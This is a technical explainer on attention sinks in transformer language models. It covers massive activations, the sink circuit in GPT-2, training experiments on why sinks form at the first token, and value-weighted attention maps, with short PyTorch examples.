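Gu and colleagues examined key length and the angle between keys and queries separately in LLaMA3-8B. From about the second layer on, the first token's keys are much shorter than average, which by itself would make its scores smaller. But the angle between its keys and the queries of later tokens is small enough to more than offset the keys' shorter length.

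In a made-up head with d = 64, every query and ordinary key has length 16, and the first key has length 8. A cosine of 0.57 with the query gives the first key a score of 16 × 8 × 0.57 / √64, or 9.1. An ordinary key at right angles to the query scores 0. A matching key is twice as long as the first key, so a cosine of about 0.36 is enough for a score of 11.4.

The sink's score doesn't have to be high, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A score of 1 against −8.1 has the same effect as 9.1 against 0. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores over all heads in each layer of LLaMA2-7B. After the first few layers, the scores between ordinary tokens were often negative, while those for the sink tokens were slightly positive.

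The first token's value vectors are also unusually short in LLaMA3-8B. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) names this a "value-state drain". It calls a head dormant for a token when the head adds little to that token's residual stream, and active otherwise. The same head can be dormant in one row of its heatmap and active in the next.

A short value may not be the whole story. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sink's value vectors also tend to point against those of other tokens. In the 1,000-key example, suppose the other values all point one way and the sink's value points the opposite way. The two contributions, 0.10 and 0.045, then partly cancel and leave an output of length 0.055. The output would be zero at a sink weight of 0.95, and would grow back to 0.05 at a weight of 1. So a brighter first column doesn't always mean a smaller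 output. (Some sinks have values that are not small at all, and a later section covers how to identify them.)

### The apostrophe head

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to BOS.

The grid below shows an idealised version of this head on "It's the cat's bed". S marks attention to BOS, and A marks attention to an apostrophe.

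```
         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
1 BOS    S
2 It     S  ·
3 '      S  ·  ·
4 s      ·  ·  A  ·
5 the    S  ·  ·  ·  ·
6 cat    S  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
7 '      S  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
8 s      ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  A  ·
9 bed    S  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
```

The value vectors fit the same rule. Barbero and colleagues found that, in the text, BOS had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and performs what they call an "approximate no-op" everywhere else.

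In the idealised grid, the average weight in column 1 is 7/9, or 0.78, so this head counts as having a sink at the usual threshold of 0.3. On a text without apostrophes, its heatmap would show only the stripe. The gaps in a first-token stripe are often more informative than the stripe, because they show which query positions have a match.

This head is in the first layer, where the residual stream at position 1 holds little besides the BOS embedding. The head's key and value matrices can therefore give BOS a high default score and a short value vector directly. But many models also have attention sinks on texts without a BOS token. Position 1 can then hold almost any word, so something other than the token's identity must make the position recognisable.

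### Massive activations

In many models, a few entries in the residual stream at position 1 grow very large after the first few layers. Sun and colleagues named these entries massive activations and roughly defined them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that depth.

For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, the residual stream at a middle layer has about 40,000 entries over all positions. At most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive entries occur in only two dimensions of the vector, at the first token and at the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token.

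These entries barely depend on the text. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest had an average of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 over 100 texts. Sun and colleagues tested what the model needs from them by changing them once, in the layer where they first appear:

| Change in LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |
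| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |

Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm. The model thus depends on the massive activations being present, but they don't need to carry information about the text.

They affect attention through normalisation. Most current models rescale the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward layer, usually with RMSNorm. It divides each entry of a position's vector by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies the result by a learned factor for that dimension.

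Vectors in LLaMA2-7B have 4,096 entries. Suppose two of them are 2,557 and −1,507, and the rest have a magnitude of about 0.2. The root mean square is then 46.4. Dividing by it, before the learned factors are applied, turns the two large entries into 55 and −32 and shrinks the rest to about 0.004. If all the entries had a magnitude of 0.2, the same division would give them a magnitude of 1. So the division nearly erases whatever distinguishes one first word from another. Li and colleagues found that the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B was still 263 times the average after the learned factors were applied.

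Each head computes its key for position 1 from this nearly constant vector, so the key is nearly constant too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the keys of sink tokens usually varied in only one or two dimensions, far fewer than the head has. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the sink token's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, while in heads without a sink they were about equally far from both.

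When two entries dominate a vector, its value also depends almost entirely on two rows of the head's value matrix. If those rows are small, the value vector at position 1 is short, and the head can still copy long value vectors from other positions.

The following code prints the massive activations of GPT-2, using the model and input loaded earlier:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)

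h = out.hidden_states[6][0]       # stream after six layers
print(h[:, [138, 378, 447]])      # one row per position
```

The first row should contain far larger numbers than the others. These three dimensions are specific to the smallest GPT-2, and other models use different ones.

### The circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains the sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 using two features of the model. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, and each head adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to all its queries.

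With a query bias, every score is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the residual stream at the query position. The other is the dot product of the bias and the key, so it is the same for every query and raises or lowers a whole column of the heatmap. In most deeper layers, the second part is much larger for position 1 than for any other position.

The circuit has three steps:

1. The first layer's feed-forward part turns the position vector of position 1 into a signal with massive entries in dimensions 138, 378 and 447.
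2. In later layers, the key matrix turns these entries into a key that points in the same direction as the query bias. The position signals of all other positions produce keys that point away from it.
3. The product of bias and key raises the score of position 1 for every query, which produces the stripe.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit by changing one component at a time. They used 300 texts of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens, and measured the average attention to position 1 from the second half of each text in layers 4 to 11.

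| Change | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the BOS token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Swap the raw position signals of positions 1 and 2 after the first feed-forward part | 0.557 |
| Swap the transformed position signals instead | 0.035 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
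| Skip all feed-forward parts | 0.283 |
| Cut the three massive dimensions out of the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Cut out three random dimensions instead | 0.563 |

Evenly spread attention would put 0.034 on the first token in these rows, so swapping the transformed signals removes essentially all of the sink. The BOS token has almost no effect beyond occupying position 1.

With the query biases removed, the first token still receives 0.251 of the attention, more than seven times an even share. Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that something besides their three components must contribute, and they warn that larger models may use a different circuit.

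### Position 1 in Llama and Qwen models

Llama models have no position vectors in the residual stream, because rotary position embedding acts only on the queries and keys. They also have no query bias. Two 2026 papers trace the attention sinks in these models to the causal mask instead, which lets position 1 attend only to itself.

According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the attention layer multiplies the normalised vector at position 1 by one fixed matrix. In trained models, this moves the vector towards a direction that triggers a very large response in an early feed-forward layer.

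The response grows with the square of the alignment because this type of feed-forward part multiplies two projections of its input. If both projections double, the output quadruples. Most tokens barely align with the trigger direction, so they stay at ordinary sizes.

The paper also reports a test of every token in the vocabulary at position 1. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of tokens developed massive activations there, and at least 98.4% did in each of the seven models tested. Most of the exceptions were characters from rare scripts, whose embeddings had probably changed little during training. Tokens rarely developed massive activations at later positions.

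Li and colleagues attribute the same difference to averaging. A later position usually averages several value vectors, and an average varies less than a single value. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 64 independent values, the variance of its output is 1/64 of the variance at position 1. On random tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the variance after the attention step fell sharply from the first position to the next few.

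In the feed-forward part of the second layer (layer 1 in code), they found a neuron with unusually large weights that responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. Its output goes mainly to a few dimensions, including 2533, one of the two where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations.

Li and colleagues tested this account with two interventions at index 10, which is the eleventh position:

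- They changed the mask so that the position could attend only to itself. It became a new sink.
- They moved its attention output further from the average output, which also made it a sink. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not, so a longer vector alone isn't enough.

Both results also held in Llama-3-8B. The first shows that the sink doesn't depend on being at the start of the text. But variance itself can't be the trigger when a text starts with BOS, because the vector at position 1 is then the same in every text, so its variance is zero. (Li and colleagues used random tokens for this reason.) The feed-forward part can instead respond to a vector that no averaging has pulled towards the mean.

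Put together, the chain in LLaMA2-7B runs as follows:

1. Position 1 attends only to itself, so its vector differs systematically from the others.
2. The feed-forward part of the second layer responds to this difference by writing massive entries into a few dimensions.
3. The residual stream carries those entries through the middle layers.
4. Before each attention part, normalisation turns the vector into a nearly constant one.
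5. In many heads, the resulting key lies close to most queries, and the value is short.
6. Near the end, a feed-forward part writes similar entries with the opposite sign and cancels them.

The last step happens in the second-to-last layer of LLaMA2-7B, so the final layer has no massive activations. This may help explain why sinks are weaker in the last layers of some models.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

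Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, offer a fourth account, based mainly on Qwen3-4B. They trace massive activations to a single layer, where normalisation first amplifies the first token and the feed-forward part then amplifies it much further. When they removed that layer's feed-forward part, large activations still appeared but faded in deeper layers. Removing the normalisation before it made the activations smaller, but they persisted.

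| Work | Models | What sets position 1 apart | Where massive activations start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | GPT-2 (124M) | Its position vector | First feed-forward part |
| *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* | Seven Llama and Qwen models, 7B to 14B | A fixed transformation, from attending only to itself | One or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward parts |
| Li and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, with checks on Llama-3-8B | No averaging with other tokens | Second feed-forward part in LLaMA2-7B |
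| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, with the layer located in ten models | Not traced further back than the amplifying layer | Normalisation and feed-forward part of one layer |

All four papers agree that an early feed-forward part produces the large entries, and that these make the first token's key nearly the same in every text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* and Li and colleagues also agree on which layer does this in LLaMA2-7B, and their explanations for position 1 are compatible. GPT-2 identifies the position differently because, unlike the Llama models, it has position vectors that label each position directly.

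In some models, massive activations at the first position depend on which token is there. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B develops them at position 1 only if that token is BOS. If the input starts with an ordinary word instead, they appear at the first period.

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether sinks need massive activations. Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations, rather than the softmax, cause sinks. But their heatmap of the amplifying layer in Qwen3-4B already shows a sink, and attention in that layer runs before the feed-forward part. They attribute this early sink to a direction already present in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1-8B, they identify layer 6 as the amplifying layer, but the sink rates from Peng and colleagues imply that practically every head has a sink by layer 2.

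The most direct evidence comes from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, which compares Llama-style models trained from scratch with one design choice changed at a time. The baseline has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Design | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each part | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
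| A squashing function for each entry in place of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention layers in place of feed-forward parts | 73.9% | 637 |
| Queries and keys of 8 numbers rather than 128 | 4.1% | 291 |

Three of these designs cut the largest activation by more than 85%, while the sink rate stayed about the same or rose. Massive activations are therefore one way to form a sink, but they aren't required. In the model with the squashing function, heads still used the first token as a stable reference point through some other mechanism.

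Giving the queries and keys fewer dimensions had the opposite effect, almost eliminating the sinks. This fits the explanation based on angles, because a head with only 8 dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys while pointing most queries towards it.

Ran-Milo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from earlier studies. GPT-2's circuit uses query biases, feed-forward layers and position encoding, but sinks also form in models that lack any one of these. Two models can therefore produce the same bright first column in different ways, and an edit that removes it from one may have no effect on the other.

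## Why training places the sink on the first token

The circuits in the previous section form during training, as the model learns to predict text, and developers don't program the sink in. A full explanation has to cover why heads develop a sink, why it forms at position 1, and what a BOS token adds. Each part needs its own evidence, because a result showing that heads need somewhere to put unused attention may not show why that place is the first token.

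### Sinks appear early in training

Gu and colleagues trained a series of small Llama-style models, changing one setting at a time. The default model had 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps on 5 billion tokens. Its sink rate was 18.2%, or about 15 of the 80 heads, measured at the usual threshold of 0.3 on 64-token texts without BOS. That is far below the rates they found in larger released models, so the useful comparisons are between models in the series.

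Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. Lower learning rates made them appear later and in fewer heads, while batch size made no difference. Sinks disappeared when the researchers trained for the same number of steps on much less text, and a further check suggested that overfitting wasn't the reason. Models therefore learn sinks, and only when they train effectively on enough data.

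### Removing the rule that rows sum to 1

If heads need a sink because each row of weights must add up to 1, removing that rule should remove the sink. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight without looking at the other scores:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a query matches none of three keys and has a score of −5 with each. Softmax still gives each key a weight of 0.33. The sigmoid gives each key 0.007, for a total of 0.02, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream and doesn't need a position with a short value vector.

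| How the model computes weights | Rows sum to 1 | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the row's total | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus 1 | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |

ELU plus 1 also gives small positive weights to negative scores. The most informative comparison is between the two sigmoid models, which differ only in whether each weight is divided by its row's total. A sink appears in 30.2% of heads with the division and in almost none without it.

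For the models without normalisation, Gu and colleagues divided each weight by its row's total before computing the sink rate. The rate therefore still measures the first token's share of the attention, so the low rates don't simply reflect smaller weights.

The result also held at 1 billion parameters, where the sigmoid cut the rate from 45.1% to 2.5% and the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. Models of these sizes can therefore predict text about as well without sinks if their heads have another way to do nothing. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks come "at least partially" from the dependence that softmax creates between the weights in a row. They didn't test models larger than 1 billion parameters.

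### Giving heads another place to put the weight

A different experiment keeps the softmax but gives each head an extra key that belongs to no token. The key is learned during training, and every query can attend to it. In one version the value paired with this key is also learned, and in another it is fixed at zero.

| Addition to each head | Sink rate on the added key | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
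|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value of zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned constant in the output, no key | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

Adding either kind of extra key removes the sink on the first token. Attention to a key whose value vector is zero carries no information, yet nearly three quarters of the heads give such a key a large share of their attention. Adding a constant vector to the output has hardly any effect on the sink, so the heads lack a key rather than a constant term in their output.

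Gu and colleagues then fixed the added value at different lengths. The sink rate on the added key fell to 44.4% at length 5 and to 1.5% at length 20, where 25.9% of heads again had a sink on the first token. A long fixed value adds the same large vector to the residual stream whenever a head attends to the extra key, and the rest of the model would have to cancel it. The first token is then more useful as a sink because the model can learn to give it a short value.

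These results fit the no-op account well. Heads need a token whose key scores highly by default and whose value adds little to the output, and they use the first token if the model's design includes no better option.

### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Experiments can't rule out that softmax models could manage without a sink if training happened to find a different solution. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one type of task, no such solution exists. (The same researcher also co-wrote the study of GPT-2's sink circuit.)

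Each text in this task starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random later position. All tokens except BOS carry random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average content of the tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. At all other positions, it must output zero. If each token carried a single number and the text were BOS, 4, 2, 6, 1, with the trigger on the 6, the correct outputs would be 0, 0, 0, 4, 0. The task is a simplified version of the behavior of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which acts after a particular token and otherwise does nothing.

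The theorem for one layer says that if a softmax model's worst error on this task is small enough, it must put nearly all its attention on BOS at every position except the trigger, in nearly all texts. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a position other than the trigger often puts a sizeable weight on an ordinary token.
2. The output there must be almost zero. Messages from several tokens could in principle cancel, but the proof rules this out by looking at shorter texts with fewer tokens. The ordinary token's own message must therefore be almost zero.
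3. This applies to many possible tokens, so there are two with clearly different content whose messages are both almost zero.
4. Place each of them between BOS and a trigger at position 3. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But the trigger receives almost nothing from either, so the model can't produce that difference, and its error can't be small.

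(The trigger also attends to itself, but this only moves the output along one fixed direction. The proof uses two tokens that differ in another direction, which is why each token needs at least two content numbers.)

The argument works because a token has the same value vector for every query, so a head can't make that vector zero for ordinary positions and informative for the trigger. The head can set the value vector of BOS to zero because the task never requires information from BOS.

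Ran-Milo also showed that attention with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1, can solve the task perfectly with no attention to BOS. Trained models matched both results. In texts of 16 tokens, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on BOS at every position except the trigger, and a ReLU model put almost none there.

The theorem guarantees much less for models with several layers. It guarantees only that, in nearly all texts where the trigger comes at position 3 or later, at least one layer has a sink at one or more ordinary positions. In a trained model with 4 layers of 4 heads, one head in the last layer had almost no attention on BOS, while others had strong sinks.

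The theorems cover models with one head per layer and no residual stream or feed-forward layers. They also require the worst-case error to be close to zero, whereas a language model can tolerate small unwanted outputs. They don't explain why the sink is at position 1, because the task puts its only token without content there.

In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) object to another of the proof's assumptions, that any two tokens that can occur together somewhere in a text can also occur at positions 2 and 3. This assumption allows the move to shorter texts, but real language has many pairs that wouldn't appear at the start of a text.

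Their own proof drops this assumption and allows for information about position. It considers a head that outputs zero for some tokens and copies an earlier token for others, and it takes for granted that BOS has a value of zero. Such a head could try to output zero without a sink in two ways:

- It could average several values that cancel. This is impossible if all the token vectors lie on the same side of some plane through the origin and the value matrix doesn't erase any direction they use, because a weighted average with positive weights then can't be zero.
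- It could make a token attend to itself and give that token a value of zero. But then no later position could copy the token.

Since neither alternative is possible, the head has to use BOS. Súkeník and colleagues checked the proof's conditions in trained models. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, every other token they measured pointed away from BOS, so all of those tokens lie on one side of a plane. The proof applies only to heads that must output exactly zero, and not all idle heads have to do so.

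### The over-mixing account

Barbero and colleagues argue that having so many idle heads helps the network as a whole because it limits how much attention averages vectors from different positions. Too much averaging makes the positions alike.

Suppose three positions hold the numbers 8, 4 and 0, and each attention layer replaces every number with an even average of itself and the earlier ones:

| Layers applied | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
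|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7 |

The gap between the highest and lowest number halves with each layer. Lee compares the process to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour remains. Barbero and colleagues call it over-mixing and distinguish two forms. In rank collapse, the vectors at all positions approach the same average as layers are added. In representational collapse, when a text ends in a repeated token, the vectors at its last two positions become almost identical as the text before them gets longer.

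The residual stream slows this down in real models, because each position keeps its earlier content. A sink slows it further, because a head that puts 0.9 of its weight on a near-zero value adds only a tenth as much of the other positions' average as it would without the sink.

Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much a small change to the starting vector at position j can alter the vector at position i after L layers. They prove an upper limit on this sensitivity:

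sensitivity(i, j) ≤ Cᴸ × Σ a_L(i, k_{L−1}) × … × a₂(k₂, k₁) × a₁(k₁, j)

a₁(k₁, j) is the weight that position k₁ puts on position j in layer 1, summed over all heads. When k₁ = j, it also includes a term for the residual stream. The other factors are the same quantity for later layers. The sum covers every path from j to i, with one step per layer. C is a constant that reflects how much any layer can amplify a change.

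For example, suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and each position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions. The residual stream adds 1 to the weight for staying at the same position. A change at position 2 can then reach position 4 by staying at position 2 in the first layer (1.5 × 0.25), moving first to position 3 (0.33 × 0.25), or moving directly to position 4 and staying there (0.25 × 1.25). These products add up to 0.77. If every row below the first instead puts 0.9 on position 1 and spreads the rest evenly, the total falls to 0.07.

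In this example, the limit for a change at position 1 rises from 1.02 to 2.79. BOS never varies, so no such change occurs when it is the first token, and a short value vector limits the damage when the first token is an ordinary word. The higher limit would be a serious disadvantage if position 1 varied from text to text and had a long value vector.

Reducing the limit on sensitivity doesn't guarantee that sensitivity itself falls. The calculation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token can alter them. It is mainly useful for suggesting predictions. More layers, more heads and longer texts all create more paths, so larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

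### Tests of over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B with a passage about Shakespeare. They changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer", which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how far the change spread through the model. Without a BOS token, the change altered the vectors at other positions much more, and the heatmaps were smoother.

In another test, they asked the model to add up longer and longer lists of numbers. The vectors at different positions stayed further from their average with BOS than without it, and this gap grew with the length of the list.

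Both results fit the account, but removing BOS can also give the model a kind of input it never saw in training. The training results below show that this can ruin a model's predictions altogether, so some of the extra spread may come from general malfunction. A cleaner test would block the sink while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

The experiments on context length avoid this problem by training separate models. Each had about 120 million parameters and was trained on 5 billion tokens, but the length of the training chunks varied. Models trained on 128-token chunks had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the chunks grew longer. All the models reached similar validation losses, so the short-chunk models weren't simply worse at predicting text.

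The rise in the sink rate from Llama 3.1 8B to 405B, reported earlier, also agrees with the prediction. But these models differ in depth, width and number of heads, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

Gu and colleagues found that the number of visible keys has a related effect. They kept the training chunks at 2,048 tokens but let each position attend only to a window of recent tokens, and small windows prevented sinks from forming. This result also has more than one explanation. A small window leaves fewer vectors to mix, but it also prevents most queries from attending to position 1, which makes a sink there much less useful.

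### Diagonal attention as an alternative

The over-mixing account depends on the premise that spreading attention more widely makes positions more alike. Súkeník and colleagues proved that this isn't always true, because the value and output matrices can transform the average in a way that keeps positions distinct. In practice, though, it usually is true. When they replaced the attention weights in LLaMA3-8B with equal weights, the average cosine similarity between positions rose sharply, and the same happened in Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B.

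A head can also avoid this mixing without a sink if each position attends only to itself, which appears as a bright main diagonal in the heatmap.

Súkeník and colleagues counted the heads that put at least 40% of their attention on the main diagonal and found 6% in GPT-2 Medium, 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% in Gemma 7B. In the Llama model, these make up more than a tenth of the heads that don't have a sink. Over-mixing therefore can't fully explain sinks, because it doesn't explain why training produces a bright column more often than a bright diagonal.

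Developers usually train with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Súkeník and colleagues suggest that this penalty is smaller for a sink than for a diagonal. A sink needs only one strong direction in the query-key matrix because all queries match the same key, whereas a diagonal needs many because each token must match its own key better than any other. If the token vectors are all at right angles to one another, the penalty grows in proportion to the number of tokens for a diagonal but only to its square root for a sink, so with 100 tokens it is 10 times as large for the diagonal.

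However, a diagonal head also updates each token. If that update is useful, a model with a sink has to produce it in a feed-forward part, which adds to the sink's cost. Súkeník and colleagues proved that the sink still has the lower cost for two families of tasks, under certain conditions. They also trained single-layer models to use one pattern or the other. In contexts longer than 100 tokens, doubling the length nearly doubled the diagonal's cost but raised the sink's by only about 6%. Both the proofs and the experiments involve a single head, and the proofs don't fully cover rotary position embedding.

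Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, seems to favour sinks. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the sink rate was 15.2% without weight decay, 18.2% at the default setting of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. It fell to almost nothing at settings so high that the model learned poorly. Weight decay can't be the only reason for sinks, because they also form without it.

### Whether the accounts compete

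The no-op account, in which a single head sometimes has nothing useful to add, is mostly compatible with the over-mixing account, in which the whole network may work better when many heads add nothing. In the account by Barbero and colleagues, a sink limits mixing by making the head a no-op.

The sigmoid experiments don't distinguish between the no-op and over-mixing accounts, because a sigmoid head can both do nothing and avoid mixing by giving every key a small weight. But the one-layer models in Ran-Milo's experiments have strong sinks even though there is no repeated averaging to slow down, so over-mixing isn't necessary for a sink to form. The no-op account is therefore the better explanation of why an individual head has a sink.

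It does less to explain why sinks become so much more common with longer training texts. Over-mixing predicted that result and remains a plausible reason why large models leave so many heads idle, but the evidence for it is indirect. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. The sigmoid models weaken that claim, since they were trained on 2,048-token chunks and matched the softmax models' loss with almost no sinks. Their results suggest that a model needs some way to limit what its heads add, which in a softmax model is usually a sink.

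In softmax models, sinks may also help training. Peng and colleagues devised two methods that make the first-token sink form earlier without adding parameters. Models trained with these methods did better on downstream tasks than an ordinary transformer, and about as well as models with Gated Attention, which gives heads an explicit way to reduce their output.

### Why position 1

Every query can attend to position 1, while a sink at position 40 would be no use to the 39 positions before it. This explains why a sink should be early, but it hardly favours position 1 over position 2, because the only query that can't attend to position 2 is the one at position 1, which can attend only to itself wherever the sink is.

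Position 1 also receives no information from other tokens, which early feed-forward layers can use to distinguish it, as the previous section described. A sink can form without position encoding. Gu and colleagues trained a model that had none, and 20.4% of its heads still had a first-token sink.

Two of their experiments changed the mask. In one, the first five tokens could all attend to one another, so every query could attend to all five, and none of the five was limited to attending to itself. The sink then appeared somewhere among the five instead of always at position 1. In the other, each position could attend only to a window of recent tokens. The sink formed on the true first token. Once the window had moved past that token, no sink formed on the earliest token still in the window, so being the earliest visible key isn't enough to make a token a sink.

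Changing the training data can move the sink too. Gu and colleagues replaced tokens at the start of each training chunk with random ones:

| Positions with random tokens in training | Sink rate at position 1 | Sink rate at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | – |
| Position 1 | 27.0% | – |
| Positions 1 and 2 | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Position 2 | 21.0% | – |

A random first token made the sink more common, which confirms that the token's meaning is irrelevant. The third row is harder to explain, because a random token at position 2 didn't attract the sink by itself, but random tokens at positions 1 and 2 together moved it to position 2. With more random tokens, sinks tended to disappear.

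Placing the same token at position 2 or 3 of every chunk had a clearer effect, always moving the sink to that token. Having the same key available in every text therefore outweighs the advantages of position 1, even when the key is at position 3 and the first two queries can't attend to it. In ordinary training, the sink usually forms on the first token because no other token is as reliably available.

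### What BOS adds

A BOS token at the start of every training text has both advantages. It is always the same token, and it occupies the first position, which every query can attend to and which receives no information from later tokens.

Barbero and colleagues tested its contribution by training models of 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, packed into chunks of 2,048. Some models never saw a separate BOS token, some saw one at the start of each document, and some saw one fixed at the start of every chunk. Two of the five setups used a plain causal mask, and the other three used a document mask. (When BOS was fixed at the start of the chunk, all tokens could attend to it, even with the document mask.)

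| Mask | BOS in training | Test text | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | None | With BOS | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| Causal | None | Without BOS | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| Causal | Start of every chunk | With BOS | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| Causal | Start of every chunk | Without BOS | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Document | None | Without BOS | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| Document | Start of each document | With BOS | 83.33% | 2.67 |
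| Document | Start of each document | Without BOS | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| Document | Start of every chunk | With BOS | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| Document | Start of every chunk | Without BOS | 0.00% | 7.78 |

(The models without a BOS token in training did see a marker at the end of each document, and that marker served as BOS in the first test.)

A model that never had a BOS token puts its sinks on whatever token comes first, and adding BOS makes no difference. BOS is therefore not the cause of first-token sinks. However, always placing BOS at the start of every chunk raises the rate of first-token sinks from about 65% to 91% with the causal mask.

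Training also makes the model depend on BOS. When BOS is removed, the sinks vanish and the loss rises from 2.69 to 7.56. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a typical probability falls from about 0.07 to 0.0005. The model doesn't move the sink to the first word, because it never had to during training. Removing BOS both eliminates the sinks and makes the input unfamiliar, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase in loss comes from each.

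Models that saw BOS at the start of each document are much more robust to its removal, which lowers their sink rate from 83% to 50% but leaves the loss almost unchanged. This is likely because developers cut training chunks at arbitrary points, so many start in the middle of a document and the models learned to handle a first position with or without BOS.

Among the models tested on familiar kinds of input, sink rates range from 28% to 91%, while losses all fall between 2.67 and 2.70. A brighter first column therefore does not mean that a model predicts text better.

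As noted earlier, removing BOS lowers the sink rate of Llama 3.1-8B only slightly but almost eliminates the sinks in Mistral-7B-v0.3. The table may also explain this difference. Mistral behaves like the small models whose training sequences always began with BOS, and Llama like those whose sequences sometimes began with other tokens. Differences in how the two companies packed their training texts would produce this pattern, though the sink rates alone can't confirm that this is the cause.

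## Testing what a first-token stripe means

A head that puts 0.9 of its attention weight on position 1 may be idle, or it may be adding a sizeable vector from position 1 to the residual stream at every later position. The heatmap looks the same in both cases because it doesn't show the value vectors. The value vectors and the head's outputs usually suggest which case applies, and changing the model while it runs can test that interpretation.

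### Weighting each cell by its value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

cell (i, j) = Aᵢⱼ × ‖vⱼ W_O‖

Here W_O is the head's output matrix and the double bars mean length. The vector vⱼ W_O is the "message" from the first section. The formula includes W_O because it can stretch or shrink a value vector before the result reaches the residual stream.

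Suppose a query puts 0.90 of its weight on BOS and 0.10 on "cat":

| Key | Weight | Length of message | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 31% |
| cat | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 69% |

"Cat" has a ninth of the weight that BOS has, but contributes more than twice as much.

This code draws on the GPT-2 model and input loaded earlier:

```python
layer, head, d = 5, 3, 64
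block = model.transformer.h[layer]
cols = slice(head * d, (head + 1) * d)

with torch.no_grad():
    out = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True,
                output_hidden_states=True)
    x = block.ln_1(out.hidden_states[layer][0])
    v = block.attn.c_attn(x)[:, 2 * 768:]     # values, all heads
    message = v[:, cols] @ block.attn.c_proj.weight[cols]

A = out.attentions[layer][0, head]
size = message.norm(dim=-1)      # one length per key position
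weighted = A * size              # value-weighted map
```

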